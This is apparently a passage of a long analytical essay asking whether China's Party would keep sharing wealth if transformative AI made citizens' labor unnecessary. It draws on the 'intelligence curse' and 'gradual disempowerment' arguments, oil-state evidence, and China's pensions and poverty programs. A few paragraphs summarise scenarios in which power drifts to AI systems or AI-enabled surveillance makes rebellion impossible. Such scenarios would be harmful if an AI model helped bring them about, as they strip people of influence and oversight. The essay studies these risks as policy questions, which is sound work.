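Others see common prosperity mainly as a campaign against private power. The Asia Society Policy Institute (ASPI 2022) calls it most significantly a political and populist strategy, meant to strengthen the Party's legitimacy, limit big private businesses and increase Xi's personal authority. The timing fits this view, since regulators had been acting against technology firms for most of a year when Xi's speech gave their actions a larger purpose. According to an article in China Leadership Monitor, policies to redistribute income and equalize access to welfare have also "barely advanced" under Xi.

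The speech itself supports this reading less well. Good Authority, a political science site, points out that Xi stressed the role of entrepreneurs and called for lower taxes on small businesses. A leader can limit billionaires' power because he fears rivals and also want poorer people to have more. The two aims conflict only if officials stop once they have brought the companies under control, which is roughly what happened in 2022.

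A third reading is that the leadership wants higher living standards but prefers to raise them through investment and work, giving households as little cash as possible. This reading fits the record best, because it explains why officials spent heavily on roads and housing for poor villages while household consumption stayed low, and why the new plan has so much about training and wages. It also doesn't assume that anybody was lying, since Xi may sincerely want common prosperity and take it to mean a country of skilled workers with good jobs and decent public services.

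The third reading has mixed implications for an economy run by AI. The leaders would want people's incomes to rise, but their preferred way of raising them would no longer work. Xiong Wansheng, a professor in Shanghai whom Βασιλούδης quotes, says that jobs no longer naturally spread wealth and that China's thin safety net makes its position harder. Yet even he advises against rushing into redistribution and wants business growth to remain the top priority.

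### A welfare state financed by state firms

China could also use the profits of state firms to pay for common prosperity. Rich democracies fund benefits mostly by taxing wages, profits and purchases. The Chinese state also owns banks, oil companies, telecommunications networks and much else, and it can use their profits directly. It has begun to do so on a limited scale. Since 2017 it has been moving 10 percent of the shares in many state firms into social security funds, and under the new five-year plan it will move more state capital there. Bulman lists these share transfers among China's recent redistributive policies. Economists cited by Caixin want more of these firms' profits to go to social spending.

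This model would matter a great deal if the state owned the AI, because the profits could then fund the universal income that Yang proposes. Chongqing tried a version of the model around 2010. Szelenyi writes that it used some of the income of state firms to fund welfare "with remarkable success." But he argues that the firms were collecting rents, money they received because of their privileged position rather than by competing, and that a lasting welfare system in a market economy has to be funded by taxes. His objection would be weaker in an automated economy, where a tax on AI profits and a dividend from state-owned AI would draw on the same income. Chongqing also showed how much such a program can depend on one patron. Bo Xilai, the Party secretary who promoted the model, lost his post in 2012 and later went to prison.

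How much citizens received would depend on the leadership's choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that output per person rises to ten times today's level of about $13,000, and that state-owned AI firms earn half of all output as profit. If social security funds hold 10 percent of the shares and the firms pay out 30 percent of their profits, the funds receive 1.5 percent of output, or about $2,000 a year for each citizen. That is slightly more than the average income that Li Keqiang cited in 2020 for the poorest 40 percent of households. If the funds hold all the shares and the firms pay out 60 percent, they receive $39,000 a year for each citizen. The state owns the AI firms in both cases, and the difference comes from two percentages that the Party would set and could change in any year.

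### Whether the aversion would outlast the need for work

The optimistic case depends on Xi's dislike of welfarism being a practical judgment about today's economy. Much of what he has said can be read that way. He worries that generous benefits make people idle and that the state can't afford them. Transformative AI would weaken both concerns, because the economy would lose almost no output when people stopped working, and a far richer government could pay for benefits that would strain today's budget. A pragmatic leader who opposed welfare for these reasons should then change his mind, as Deng's generation did about collective farming.

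Xi warned against excessive social security "even in the future," when the state has more money, so affordability can't be his only concern. But he was probably imagining a richer version of the present economy, in which most adults still had jobs and generous benefits might lead them to work less.

The pandemic is a better test, because the government itself kept many people from working during the lockdowns of 2020 and so had little reason to fear that cash would make them lazy. Other governments sent their citizens large payments, but Beijing mostly refused to. Bloomberg's *Xi's AI Nightmare Is an Out-of-Control Welfare State* (2026) attributes this partly to debt left over from the 2008 stimulus and partly to Xi's fear that handouts would set a precedent that could later hurt him and the Party. Concern about work incentives can also hardly explain why the state pays very low pensions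 to elderly villagers, including those in their eighties.

Xi also expressed the fear of precedent when he remarked that benefits can't come down once they have gone up. AI would not remove this concern. People who have received an income for ten years come to regard it as theirs, and a leadership that wants to stay free to spend on chips, weapons or a new priority has reason not to create that expectation. The leadership overcame its reluctance with the childcare subsidy, but it did so for something it badly wanted, and it kept the payment small.

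There may also be a moral objection. In the August speech, Xi said that a happy life comes from hard work, and he criticized "lying flat," the term young Chinese people use for giving up on ambition and doing the minimum. If the objection is that people need work for their character, it would still apply when machines can do the work better.

A leadership that dislikes welfarism might create work for people instead. Local governments in China already create "public welfare posts" for people who can't find jobs, and the new plan keeps them as a safety net. In an automated economy, the state could pay hundreds of millions of people to tend parks, visit the elderly or monitor machines that don't need monitoring. Most of these wages would in effect be public transfers. The Party could share a great deal this way without approving of handouts, and its dislike of them would affect the form of the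 payments more than the amount. But each recipient would have a supervisor who could take the wage away.

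## The argument that the gains depended on needing workers

According to the labor-dependence thesis, ordinary people gained so much from the reforms because the Party needed productive citizens, and the Party would stop spreading wealth if it no longer needed them. If a shoe factory in Guangdong had stopped paying its workers in 2005, it would have lost the workers, and the local government would have lost the tax on the shoes. By contrast, a government that pays people to monitor machines that need no monitoring can stop paying them and lose nothing.

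### The thesis in premises

The full argument has four premises:

1. Leaders mainly want to stay in power and to have resources for their own projects.
2. They therefore spend money on ordinary people only when this brings in revenue or makes their own position safer.
3. In reform-era China, ordinary people's work produced most of the output and most of what the state could tax, so policies that raised incomes also served the Party.
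4. Transformative AI would produce output and revenue without those people, and would leave them less able to threaten the leadership.

Therefore a Party that controlled transformative AI would have little reason to keep sharing wealth.

Premise 1 is stronger than the argument needs. The argument still works if leaders cared somewhat about people's welfare, but not enough to support it once it stopped being useful. Premise 3 has good support, since higher labor income accounts for most of the fall in rural poverty. But it shows only that the Party's interests coincided with the public's, and the forecast depends on which of these the leaders were acting on.

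### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of online essays by Drago and Laine, applies the thesis to governments and companies everywhere. They argue that powerful organizations invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten an organization's hold on power by voting or revolting. Silicon Valley companies cook meals and do laundry for their programmers because a good programmer could leave for a competitor. A state builds schools because educated workers produce more for it to tax.

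AI would weaken the first reason by doing the work more cheaply than people. Companies would stop hiring, and governments would get their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use AI, so spending on schools and clinics would bring in no revenue. AI would also weaken the second reason, because better surveillance would reveal most threats early and cheap drones could defeat an armed uprising.

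Some people object that parents will always want a human teacher for their children, and Drago and Laine accept that this is probably true. But a government that gained nothing from educated citizens would have no financial reason to pay the teachers.

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because AI keeps improving and doesn't run out. An oil industry still needs some human workers, and a government that expects its oil to run out has a reason to develop its people's skills.

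### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument. It says societies serve people partly because of deliberate acts such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because economies and governments need human labor and thinking, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy and cooperative. The influence people have from being needed is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

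Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out, so they have depended more than people in democracies on the influence they have because the state needs them. Kulveit and colleagues describe three sources of this influence: citizens pay taxes, write and apply the laws, and staff the police and army, where they can refuse orders. Provided the leaders could control them, AI officials would not take bribes or build their own factions, which makes them attractive to a government that values control.

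Drago and Laine are mostly concerned that power would go to the people who own the AI. Kulveit and colleagues think it could also shift to the AI systems themselves without anyone planning it, because organizations that kept humans in charge would lose to competitors that didn't.

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. People who are relatively disempowered lose influence but may live well on public payments or investment income, while those who are absolutely disempowered struggle to obtain food or energy in a rich economy. So an optimist about the Party could accept much of the paper and still expect people to have comfortable incomes, at least for a time.

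Both arguments assume that AI will eventually replace nearly all human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalled when AI could do half of all jobs, the Party would need fewer workers, but still hundreds of millions.

### Where rulers get money and soldiers

The underlying theory predates AI. Charles Tilly, who studied how European states formed, argued that rulers became more responsive because they relied on their subjects for taxes, labor and military service. A ruler who must persuade farmers to pay taxes and serve in the army has to offer them something in return.

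Rulers with other sources of income could avoid this bargain. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, its authors cite the sociologist Miguel Centeno on nineteenth-century Peru. The government earned so much from guano, seabird droppings that foreigners bought as fertilizer, that it abolished other taxes and never built a modern tax administration. One of those taxes had fallen most heavily on the poor, so being unnecessary to the state had some benefits for them, though it also meant that the state had little contact with them.

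Weapons had a similar effect in the ancient world. *The Intelligence Curse* recounts that bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and power became concentrated. Iron was common enough to arm many foot soldiers, and economic inequality fell. An army of robots controlled by a few leaders would concentrate power as bronze did.

### What a self-interested Party would have done

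In 1980 China had a huge rural workforce that produced very little per person. Leaders who cared only about their own power and revenue would have wanted those people to produce more, and many of the policies that would achieve this also reduced poverty.

| Policy | What households gained | What the Party gained | What the Party would gain if AI did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | Access to better-paid jobs | Workers who could follow written instructions and learn a trade | Little economically, though schools can also teach obedience |
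| Rural roads | Buyers for crops, and a way to reach jobs | More trade to tax, and easier control of remote areas | Roads wherever machines, minerals or police had to travel |
| Freer migration | City wages | Inexpensive labor for export factories | Little |

How the Party loosened controls on migration also fits the thesis. Cities accepted rural migrants as workers long before they offered them the same services as registered residents. An employer who wanted labor at the lowest cost would have done the same. A caring government that was short of money might also have done so, but the restrictions outlasted the worst of the poverty.

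The Party's dependence on workers was less direct than Tilly's theory suggests. Personal income tax has brought in only a small share of China's government revenue. The state has collected far more from companies and from taxes included in prices, so it never had to bargain with individual taxpayers as European rulers did. It needed citizens because they made and bought the goods it taxed. If machines made the goods, the state could keep collecting the same taxes from the same companies, and the Party could stop depending on its citizens' work.

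### Why the record barely separates the motives

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how little these policies reveal about motives. Suppose the leaders either cared about people's welfare and would have shared wealth even without needing workers, or shared it because they needed workers. Someone who considers these explanations equally likely then learns that the Party built schools and roads and let people move to better jobs.

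A caring leadership might have done all this with a probability of 0.5, since well-meaning governments often choose bad policies. A self-interested leadership that needed workers might have done it with a probability of 0.4, since some governments of that kind simply steal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

P(caring, given the policies) = (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.25 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.56

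Someone who started out 50 percent confident that the leaders cared would move to about 56 percent on this evidence, and someone who started at 20 percent would move to about 24 percent.

The result depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 1.25 here, so likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.72 would also give 56 percent. The enormous size of the fall in poverty therefore doesn't help the optimist much, because a leadership that needed a billion productive people would also have wanted their incomes to rise a lot.

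The dozens of helpful policies an optimist might cite are not independent pieces of evidence. A leadership that has decided to grow through factories will want roads, literate workers and migrants together, so learning about the second and third policies adds little after the first. Treating ten such policies as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, would raise an even prior to about 90 percent, which overstates the case for optimism.

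The government's treatment of people whose work it did not need and who could not threaten it would be more informative evidence. Suppose a caring leadership would treat them well with a probability of 0.5, and a self-interested one with a probability of 0.05. If we start with even odds that the leadership is caring, good treatment would raise that probability to about 91 percent, and neglect would lower it to about 34 percent. Neglect changes the estimate less because a caring government may also lack money or have other priorities. In China, the closest cases are elderly villagers and laid-off state workers. Oil-rich countries also offer evidence, because their governments have lived for decades on income that required little work from most citizens.

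### What oil states did with their money

Political scientists have made opposite predictions about rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil. Some expect the rulers of these states to pacify the population with generous welfare. Others expect them to neglect the population, because schools and clinics would add little to the government's income and because healthier, better-educated people are more capable of challenging their rulers.

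Rulers with large incomes from natural resources have sometimes greatly improved their people's lives and sometimes left most of them in poverty. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014, each country's natural resources earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year. Sultan Qaboos ruled Oman and Teodoro Obiang ruled Equatorial Guinea throughout that period. Both men had taken power in the 1970s, when their countries were desperately poor. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, well below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109 and remained above the African average of 89. Obiang's small circle kept the oil money, and most people remained extremely poor.

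So a simple version of the thesis, that rulers always neglect workers they don't need, is false. Some writers on AI overlook this. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is hard to reconcile with Oman's fall in child mortality, which was one of the fastest in the world.

The broader statistics are also weaker evidence that oil harms development than they seem. Most studies find that oil income goes with worse health and schooling, but many of them compare oil states with other countries that have the same output per person. Oil raises output before a country has had time to build hospitals or train teachers, so oil states do badly in this comparison. Eibl and Hertog report that a few studies avoid this problem by matching countries on conditions before the oil, and that these studies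 find resources improved human development.

Norway is the best-known success. Its oil fund held more than $1.7 trillion when *The Intelligence Curse* appeared, or over $300,000 per person. But *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press, long before it found oil. China has no comparable check on its leaders. Norway also gets only about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, so it still needs its citizens to work, and its success is weak evidence about a state that doesn't need them to.

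A commenter on LessWrong reasonably objects that Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, another of Drago and Laine's examples, differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove anything. Congo's $24 trillion in minerals is also mostly still underground, so it isn't money that leaders chose to keep. Comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea is better because their incomes were similar, but two countries alone cannot show what made the difference.

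### How threats turned oil money into welfare

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to what rulers feared. They expect oil-rich leaders to keep the money unless an organized mass movement threatens to take over the central government. Leaders then use welfare to weaken support for the movement, and oil income lets them pay for it without taxing the elite or cutting the army.

The idea came from Oman. Sultan Said, who ruled when the country discovered oil, refused to spend much on his people. In 1968 he allocated 75 percent of the budget to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." Meanwhile, a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar had become openly Marxist and aimed to liberate the whole country, and another leftist group was organizing in the cities.

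In July 1970 Qaboos overthrew his father, the sultan, with British support. Confidential British records show that both Qaboos and the British thought development was necessary to prevent a revolution. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Qaboos also kept expanding the army, which defeated the Dhofar rebels by 1976.

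Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern worldwide. For each country where a movement became a serious threat, they used a statistical method to estimate what would have happened without the threat, based on other countries and on the country's own earlier trend. They compared this estimate with the actual outcome over the next 15 years. For enrollment in secondary school, the average differences in percentage points were:

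| Aim of the movement | Oil-rich countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over the central government | +15.0 | −0.5 |
| Separating a region from the country | +0.4 | −5.5 |

The −0.5 and +0.4 are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Access to health care and basic education also became more equal in oil-rich countries where a movement threatened the central government. Repression increased after every kind of threat, so these rulers used welfare and force together.

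The 15-point figure comes from only nine countries, and movements do not arise at random. The result holds for leftist movements but not for the few religious and right-wing ones. The study also did not test whether oil-rich rulers who face no threat provide less welfare than rulers without oil.

Still, the finding gives little reason for optimism about what the Party would do. China has thousands of protests a year but no organized movement that could take over the government, and Eibl and Hertog do not expect scattered protests to produce a lasting response. However, the Party expanded rural health insurance in the 2000s without facing such a movement, so that expansion did not require a threat like Oman's.

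### Three objections to relying on threats

Drago and Laine give three reasons why Eibl and Hertog's finding should not reassure people living under an autocracy with advanced AI.

Their first objection is that a ruler under threat would still prefer to keep the money, so the underlying incentive to neglect people remains. This is true, but it matters only if the threat fades, because a family can use a new clinic whatever the ruler would have preferred.

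The second objection is that a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression later. Oman is evidence against this. Leftist movements had almost disappeared there by the late 1970s, yet the government still provides generous public services. Eibl and Hertog argue that welfare programs tend to last, partly because cutting them would give opponents a cause to unite around.

But AI could make opposition ineffective, which is the third objection. A state that detected every potential uprising and stopped it with drones would have less reason to worry about giving people a shared grievance. Qaboos relied on human soldiers, and Omanis could have rebelled again at any time. Oman therefore shows that welfare can outlast an active threat, but not whether it would survive once rebellion had become impossible.

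### Whether ideology and habit would last

Critics of the thesis argue that people do not constantly reassess their interests. Officials who have built schools for forty years may continue out of habit, and leaders who grew up with the language of common prosperity may believe it. Oman's experience supports the point about habit.

*The Intelligence Curse* acknowledges that cultures and institutions are slow to change but argues that incentives override them in the long run. It cites the historian Ian Morris, who found that nearly all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, whatever they had believed before. Competition drives the change, because a state that organizes itself badly for the technology of its time loses wars or falls behind, and others copy the winners.

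Competition of this kind can take centuries. In the discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, a LessWrong commenter considers it too weak and slow to worry about compared with an AI-assisted coup or AI propaganda. The authors reply that calendar time may be the wrong measure. Presumably, if AI compressed a century of change into a decade, habits would protect people for much less time. This is plausible, but nobody knows how fast institutions would adapt if everything else were changing quickly.

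Habit can only preserve programs that already exist. The Chinese state is used to running schools and health insurance, so these might survive for a long time, but it has little experience of paying every citizen an income. *Position* urges governments to tax AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens, and the same reasoning applies to the Party. If China started a universal payment while it still needed workers, habit would give the payment some support later.

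Ideology is an uncertain protection too. The Party's doctrine includes both common prosperity and Xi's aversion to welfarism, and future leaders could emphasize whichever suited them. The Party's leaders have also changed doctrine quickly when it got in their way, as they did with collective farming.

### What sharing would cost in a much richer China

The most practical reply is that abundance would make sharing cheap. If AI raised China's output to ten times today's level, five percent of the new output would equal half of everything China now produces in a year.

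Chinese households consumed about 39 percent of output in 2020, so the 5 percent would pay for everything they now consume, with more than a fifth left over. It comes to about $6,500 a year per person, compared with average consumption today of about $5,000. An equal payment would also help poor families most, because they now consume far less than average. Even leaders who cared only slightly about their citizens might agree to give up 5 percent.

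The calculation assumes that necessities would cost about what they do now. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could compete with people for land, energy and raw materials and drive up their prices. If rent and electricity became five times as expensive, $6,500 would buy far less. Even abundance is finite, as Laine noted in an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, and the leaders might want the money for ambitious projects such as weapons or space programs.

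Drago and Laine also argue that a country paying its citizens an income could fall behind rivals that invested the money instead. This effect might be small. If one country reinvested all its output and doubled in size every year, while an otherwise identical country gave 5 percent of its output to its citizens and grew by 95 percent a year, the second would be about 22 percent smaller after ten years, or between four and five months behind. A leadership that expected a war might consider that gap too large, but a country at peace would survive it.

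If people could still rebel, leaders would also have to consider how much to share. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that transferring large shares of oil wealth can prevent violent conflict, while transferring small shares can trigger it. It also finds that direct payments to people prevent conflict better than payments to local governments. Five percent of national income might keep everyone comfortable but still be a small enough share to trigger conflict.

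A harder problem is that leaders who make the payment voluntarily can also cancel it. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that they do, because of a new leader, a crisis or a change of priorities. The chance that the payment lasts 50 years without interruption is then about 36 percent (0.98^50). They might restore it later, but people with no other income could suffer badly in the meantime.

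The gains of the reform era were better protected than an AI-funded income would be. Families held their plots only under contract, so the Party could have taken the land back in 1990, but it would have lost grain and revenue. If it canceled an AI-funded income in 2060, it would lose nothing it needed and would have more money to spend on other things.

An optimist can answer that the Party could make the payment hard to cancel, for example by giving each citizen shares in AI companies. This would help if courts or voters could stop the leaders from taking the shares back. In China the leaders control the courts, so citizens would keep the shares only as long as the leaders let them.

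### Democracies and companies

Finally, defenders of the Party can point out that the thesis also applies outside China. An American company that owned transformative AI wouldn't need workers either, and an elected government could fund itself by taxing AI companies. Drago and Laine agree, since their argument is about powerful organizations in general.

Companies are an especially poor alternative if they answer only to their owners. *The Intelligence Curse* gives the example of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had voluntarily limited how much profit it could keep, with anything above the limit going to the world. By 2025, before those profits had arrived, it was changing its structure to remove the limit.

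One advantage of democracies is that unemployed citizens can still vote. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to avoid the curse. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident that it would be enough, because elections could continue while politicians increasingly relied on AI to write laws and explain them.

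This reply is a good answer to anyone who uses the thesis to argue that the Party would be uniquely selfish. A Chinese citizen might reasonably trust the Party more than a foreign company that owed her nothing. But the reply doesn't make the reform era good evidence about how the Party would use transformative AI, because the Party needed the farmers and factory workers who gained after 1978.

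## How the Party treated people whose work it did not need

Some groups in reform-era China did little work that the economy needed, so the Party's treatment of them helps show whether it had reasons to help people other than needing their work. State firms cut tens of millions of jobs around the turn of the century. Elderly villagers produced little that the state could tax, and poor families in remote mountain areas added little to national output.

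If the Party shared wealth only because it needed labor, we would expect it to have spent almost nothing on any of these people. If it shared because it needed consent, we would expect it to have helped the former state workers, who lived close together in cities and could organize strikes, and mostly ignored the others. If its leaders cared about welfare, we would expect them to have helped everyone, and the poorest most.

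### Workers laid off from state firms

According to Solinger's *Labor Market Reform and The Plight of the Laid-Off Proletariat* (2001), about a third of workers in state firms had been considered surplus for years. Mass dismissals followed the Party congress of late 1997.

In 1998 the government required state firms with laid-off workers to set up re-employment centers. According to *China's social security white paper* (China Daily, 2004), workers who registered received an allowance slightly above the local unemployment benefit for up to three years, and the center paid their pension, medical and unemployment insurance contributions. The local government, the firm and social insurance funds were each supposed to cover a third of the cost. A firm that was cutting jobs because it was losing money must have found it hard to pay its share. Some firms instead gave workers a lump sum for their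 years of service and owed them nothing more.

Someone still out of work after three years could claim unemployment insurance. The last resort was dibao, a minimum-income guarantee for households whose income per person was below a line the local government set.

The white paper, a government document, reports that about 24 million people registered at the centers from 1998 to 2003, that nearly 19 million of them found new jobs, and that everyone registered received the allowance in full and on time. But Xie (2003), published by a research center under the State Council, gives re-employment rates of only 42 percent in 1999, 36 percent in 2000 and 30 percent in 2001.

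These figures may be compatible. If the yearly rates applied to everyone still looking for work, about 74 percent of those who lost their jobs at the start of 1999 would have found new ones by the end of 2001. The white paper's total is 79 percent. Still, the falling rates suggest finding work was getting harder, and many of the new jobs may have been worse than the old ones.

*How has Economic Restructuring Affected China's Urban Workers?* reports much more hardship, based on a survey of five large cities at the end of 2001. Unemployment was above 10 percent in all five. Older workers and women suffered most, and health benefits fell sharply. Public programs reached few of the people who had lost or left jobs, and most relied on relatives, usually in the same household. The government could have paid everyone on its registers and still missed most of those who needed help, because the centers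 served only workers from state firms. Xie counts 2 million people from other firms who were still jobless at the end of 2002, in addition to 4.1 million from state firms.

Official unemployment figures are inconclusive. *Long Run Trends in Unemployment and Labor Force Participation in China* calls them abnormally low and suspiciously stable. The official count of laid-off state workers fell to 1.53 million by the end of 2004, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué on Labor and Social Security in 2004*. But it fell partly because, from 2001, firms began ending contracts outright instead of sending workers to reemployment centers.

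The need for consent explains this case best. Solinger (2000) describes unpaid wages and pensions, steadily growing layoffs and more frequent strikes. The government created the centers while this was happening. Zhang's *Welfare Reform and the Mobilization Power of the Displaced Workers in China* reports that protests by laid-off workers peaked in 1999 and then declined, even as other kinds of protest increased. Zhang examines whether welfare reform weakened the workers' ability to organize. New jobs, retirement and policing could also have contributed to the decline.

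The order in which the government introduced dibao also suggests that it was worried about unrest. Cities began to offer dibao in 1997, but it did not reach all of the much poorer countryside until 2007. A leadership guided by need would have started in the villages. The government did have some reason to start in the cities, since villagers had land to fall back on and city workers had lost benefits their firms used to provide.

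### How well dibao reached the poor

Rural dibao grew quickly, to more than 52 million recipients in 2010, and then shrank to 34.5 million by 2019. According to the World Bank, rural dibao paid an average of 272 yuan a month that year, and urban dibao paid 8.6 million people an average of 503 yuan. Together the two programs cost about 0.16 percent of GDP.

Many poor people received nothing. Local governments short of money set low income limits, and in 2015 the limit was below the official poverty line in about half of poor counties. Officials later raised the limits above the poverty line everywhere, but local rules still excluded most people who could work, even if their incomes were low enough to qualify. Migrants in the cities often missed out too.

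Some form of social insurance or assistance reached 76 percent of the poorest fifth of rural Chinese households in 2013, compared with an average of 57 percent in upper-middle-income countries. But only 18 percent received help from cash programs. Dibao, the minimum income guarantee, reduced the rural poverty rate by about 0.6 percentage points.

Excluding people who can work from welfare makes some sense where jobs exist, and it fits Xi's dislike of "welfarism." But the same rules could deny welfare to a healthy 40-year-old whose job AI had eliminated.

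### Pensions for elderly villagers

Until 2009 the state mostly left families to support old people in the countryside. A rural pension scheme from 1992 worked like a savings account and paid very little, and by 2005 fewer than 3 percent of those eligible belonged to it.

The New Rural Pension Scheme began in September 2009 and reached every county by the end of 2012. Villagers aged 60 or over who enrolled received 55 yuan a month (about $9), whatever they had earned before. Huang and Zhang point out in *The Power of Social Pensions* that in Shandong province this would buy a bowl of rice or one large steamed bun a day. But about 8 percent of elderly villagers had been living on less than 55 yuan a month.

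Huang and Zhang compared counties that introduced the pension at different times, using surveys with more than 70,000 observations. People old enough to receive it spent more on food and did less farm work. They were also less likely to be disabled or underweight, and the death rate among those aged 65 and over fell by 12 percent. The government had not chosen the early counties at random, so other changes there could explain these results. But younger villagers, and older people with urban registration in the same counties, showed no similar gains in health.

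If that estimate is right, even a tiny pension kept many people alive, and one would expect leaders who cared about welfare to have raised it quickly. Instead, the minimum rose from 55 yuan a month to 143 in seven steps, according to Yicai Global's *China Reaffirms Plans to Increase Basic Pension*. Wu's *China’s rural pensions in focus as lawmakers fight for farmers’ fair share* reports that it went up by 20 yuan for the third year running in 2026, to 163 yuan. That is about 8 percent of average rural disposable income, which was 24,456 yuan per person in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Households’ Income and Consumption Expenditure in 2025*.

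Most pensioners receive somewhat more than the minimum, but still far less than retired employees and officials.

| Monthly pension, yuan | Median in a survey, 2021–2023 | Average in official data |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers and others without formal jobs | 125 | 246 |
| Retired urban employees | 3,000 | 3,825 |
| Retired officials | 4,500 | about 6,400 |

The medians come from a national survey of older people described in UDN's *大陸養老金差異大 機關事業單位為居民類36倍*. The median in the second row is for retired company employees, and the one in the third is for staff of public institutions and government offices. The average for urban retirees comes from Caixin Global's *China's Retiree Pension Hike for 2025 Is the Smallest on Record* (2025). The other two averages come from The Star's *A rare debate about inequality* (2026), which gives the one for officials as $940.

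Urban employees paid much more into the system, so they have a claim to larger pensions. But the state funds most of the farmers' pension and sets its amount. In 2019 the farmers' pension cost 0.3 percent of GDP and supported 160 million people, according to the World Bank, while pensions for 127 million urban retirees cost 4.9 percent.

Many old villagers therefore keep working. A 2020 survey cited by UDN found that nearly 70 percent of their income came from work. Hu Yi, the researcher who analyzed it, describes a trap at around age 70, when earnings fall and pensions don't make up the difference. Guo Fenglian, a village leader and member of the national legislature, told a reporter that she had seen farmers in their eighties and nineties in the fields, some with canes.

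### The debate over raising the pension

Guo was one of at least nine legislators who publicly called for higher farmers' pensions in March 2026, according to Pekingnology's *China’s Farmers’ Pensions and the Politics of Waiting* (2026). The proposals were modest. China Services Info's *Rural elderly care system to be revamped* reports that Lu Qingguo, a deputy from Hebei, suggested 300 yuan a month in 2026, 500 by 2030 and 800 by 2035. Liu Shijin, a former deputy director of the State Council's research center, had proposed 620 yuan within three years and 1,000 two years after that.

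Many economists support a large increase in rural pensions because old villagers would spend the money, and China's economy is short of demand. Other supporters say it would repay farmers for decades of low crop prices and special taxes. The repayment argument has had a lot of public support, but it would do little for people in an automated economy who had never had the chance to work.

Raising the average monthly pension from 246 yuan to 500 for all 180 million recipients would cost about 550 billion yuan a year, roughly 0.4 percent of China's output. The finance minister said in March that government revenue was under pressure, and it was, especially for local governments that used to rely on land sales. But the same government was increasing military spending and investing heavily in AI. Neither the annual government report nor the new five-year plan endorsed a large pension increase,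 but a rural development plan issued in June promises higher basic pensions, according to China Daily's *Plan aims to raise rural incomes over next five years* (2026).

A higher pension might even raise output by enough to cover its cost. *How Rural Pensions Boosted China's Economy* (Gai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that pensioners cut back on farm work and spent more time looking after grandchildren, which freed younger relatives to take city jobs. Young workers in households with an eligible older person became 4.2 percentage points more likely to work in the cities. People who moved because of the pension earned 86 percent more a day. Using an economic model, Gai and colleagues estimate that the scheme raised China's GDP by 2.4 percent, and that pensions five times as large would add another 4.2 percent.

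The estimate of such large effects from such small payments depends heavily on the model. But the result makes the pension harder to use as a test of motives, because even a government that wanted only labor would have had a reason to introduce it. Labor probably wasn't the original reason, since Gai and colleagues say the main aim was to support the elderly and describe the effect on migration as unexpected.

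The low pension is hard to reconcile with a strong concern for welfare. It better fits a mild concern that leaders act on when doing so costs little and nobody is likely to cause trouble. An optimist can point out that the scheme exists, and that a legislature which usually praises the government's plans openly criticized this one. Peng Yuanwen, a journalist who has written more than 30 articles on the subject since January 2025, is encouraged because nobody can now defend a 20-yuan increase as meaningful. He may be right, but public sympathy has so far brought pensioners little money.

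### The campaign in remote villages

The Party did much more for the remaining rural poor between 2013 and 2020, and this campaign is the strongest evidence for optimism about how it would use transformative AI. Many of these people lived far from any large employer, and China could easily have grown without them. They also had little ability to threaten the leadership.

Earlier programs had sent money to poor counties and villages, but by then more than a third of poor people lived outside the designated villages. The new campaign targeted individual households instead. The statistics bureau estimated how many poor people each province had, and officials divided those totals into local quotas. About 800,000 officials went to the villages to decide which families to register as poor. Few families had reliable income records, so the officials also looked at their houses and belongings.

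Officials made many mistakes when they first registered poor families. They included some families that weren't poor and left out some that were. Higher officials ordered new checks and set up a telephone hotline for complaints. They also had to monitor claims that families had escaped poverty, because local officials had a strong incentive to exaggerate. The Party had made its secretaries at every level, down to the village, responsible for meeting the targets.

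By early 2020 the Party had sent 2.9 million officials and state-firm employees to poor villages, some for several years. They were supposed to find out what each household needed. One family might get a loan to raise cattle, another a safer house or help with school costs. Under a relocation program, 14 percent of registered households in officially designated poor counties and 7 percent of those elsewhere moved to safe housing. Moving could bring a family closer to schools and clinics but farther from its fields, making it more dependent on finding paid work.

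Richer provinces also had to help poorer ones. Fujian, on the coast, sent money, doctors and teachers to Yuanzhou, a poor district of Ningxia in the northwest. It also recruited workers there, and its local government paid each one 13,500 yuan after six months in a Fujian factory. Nearly 3,000 people went in the first eleven months of 2020, almost half of them from registered poor households.

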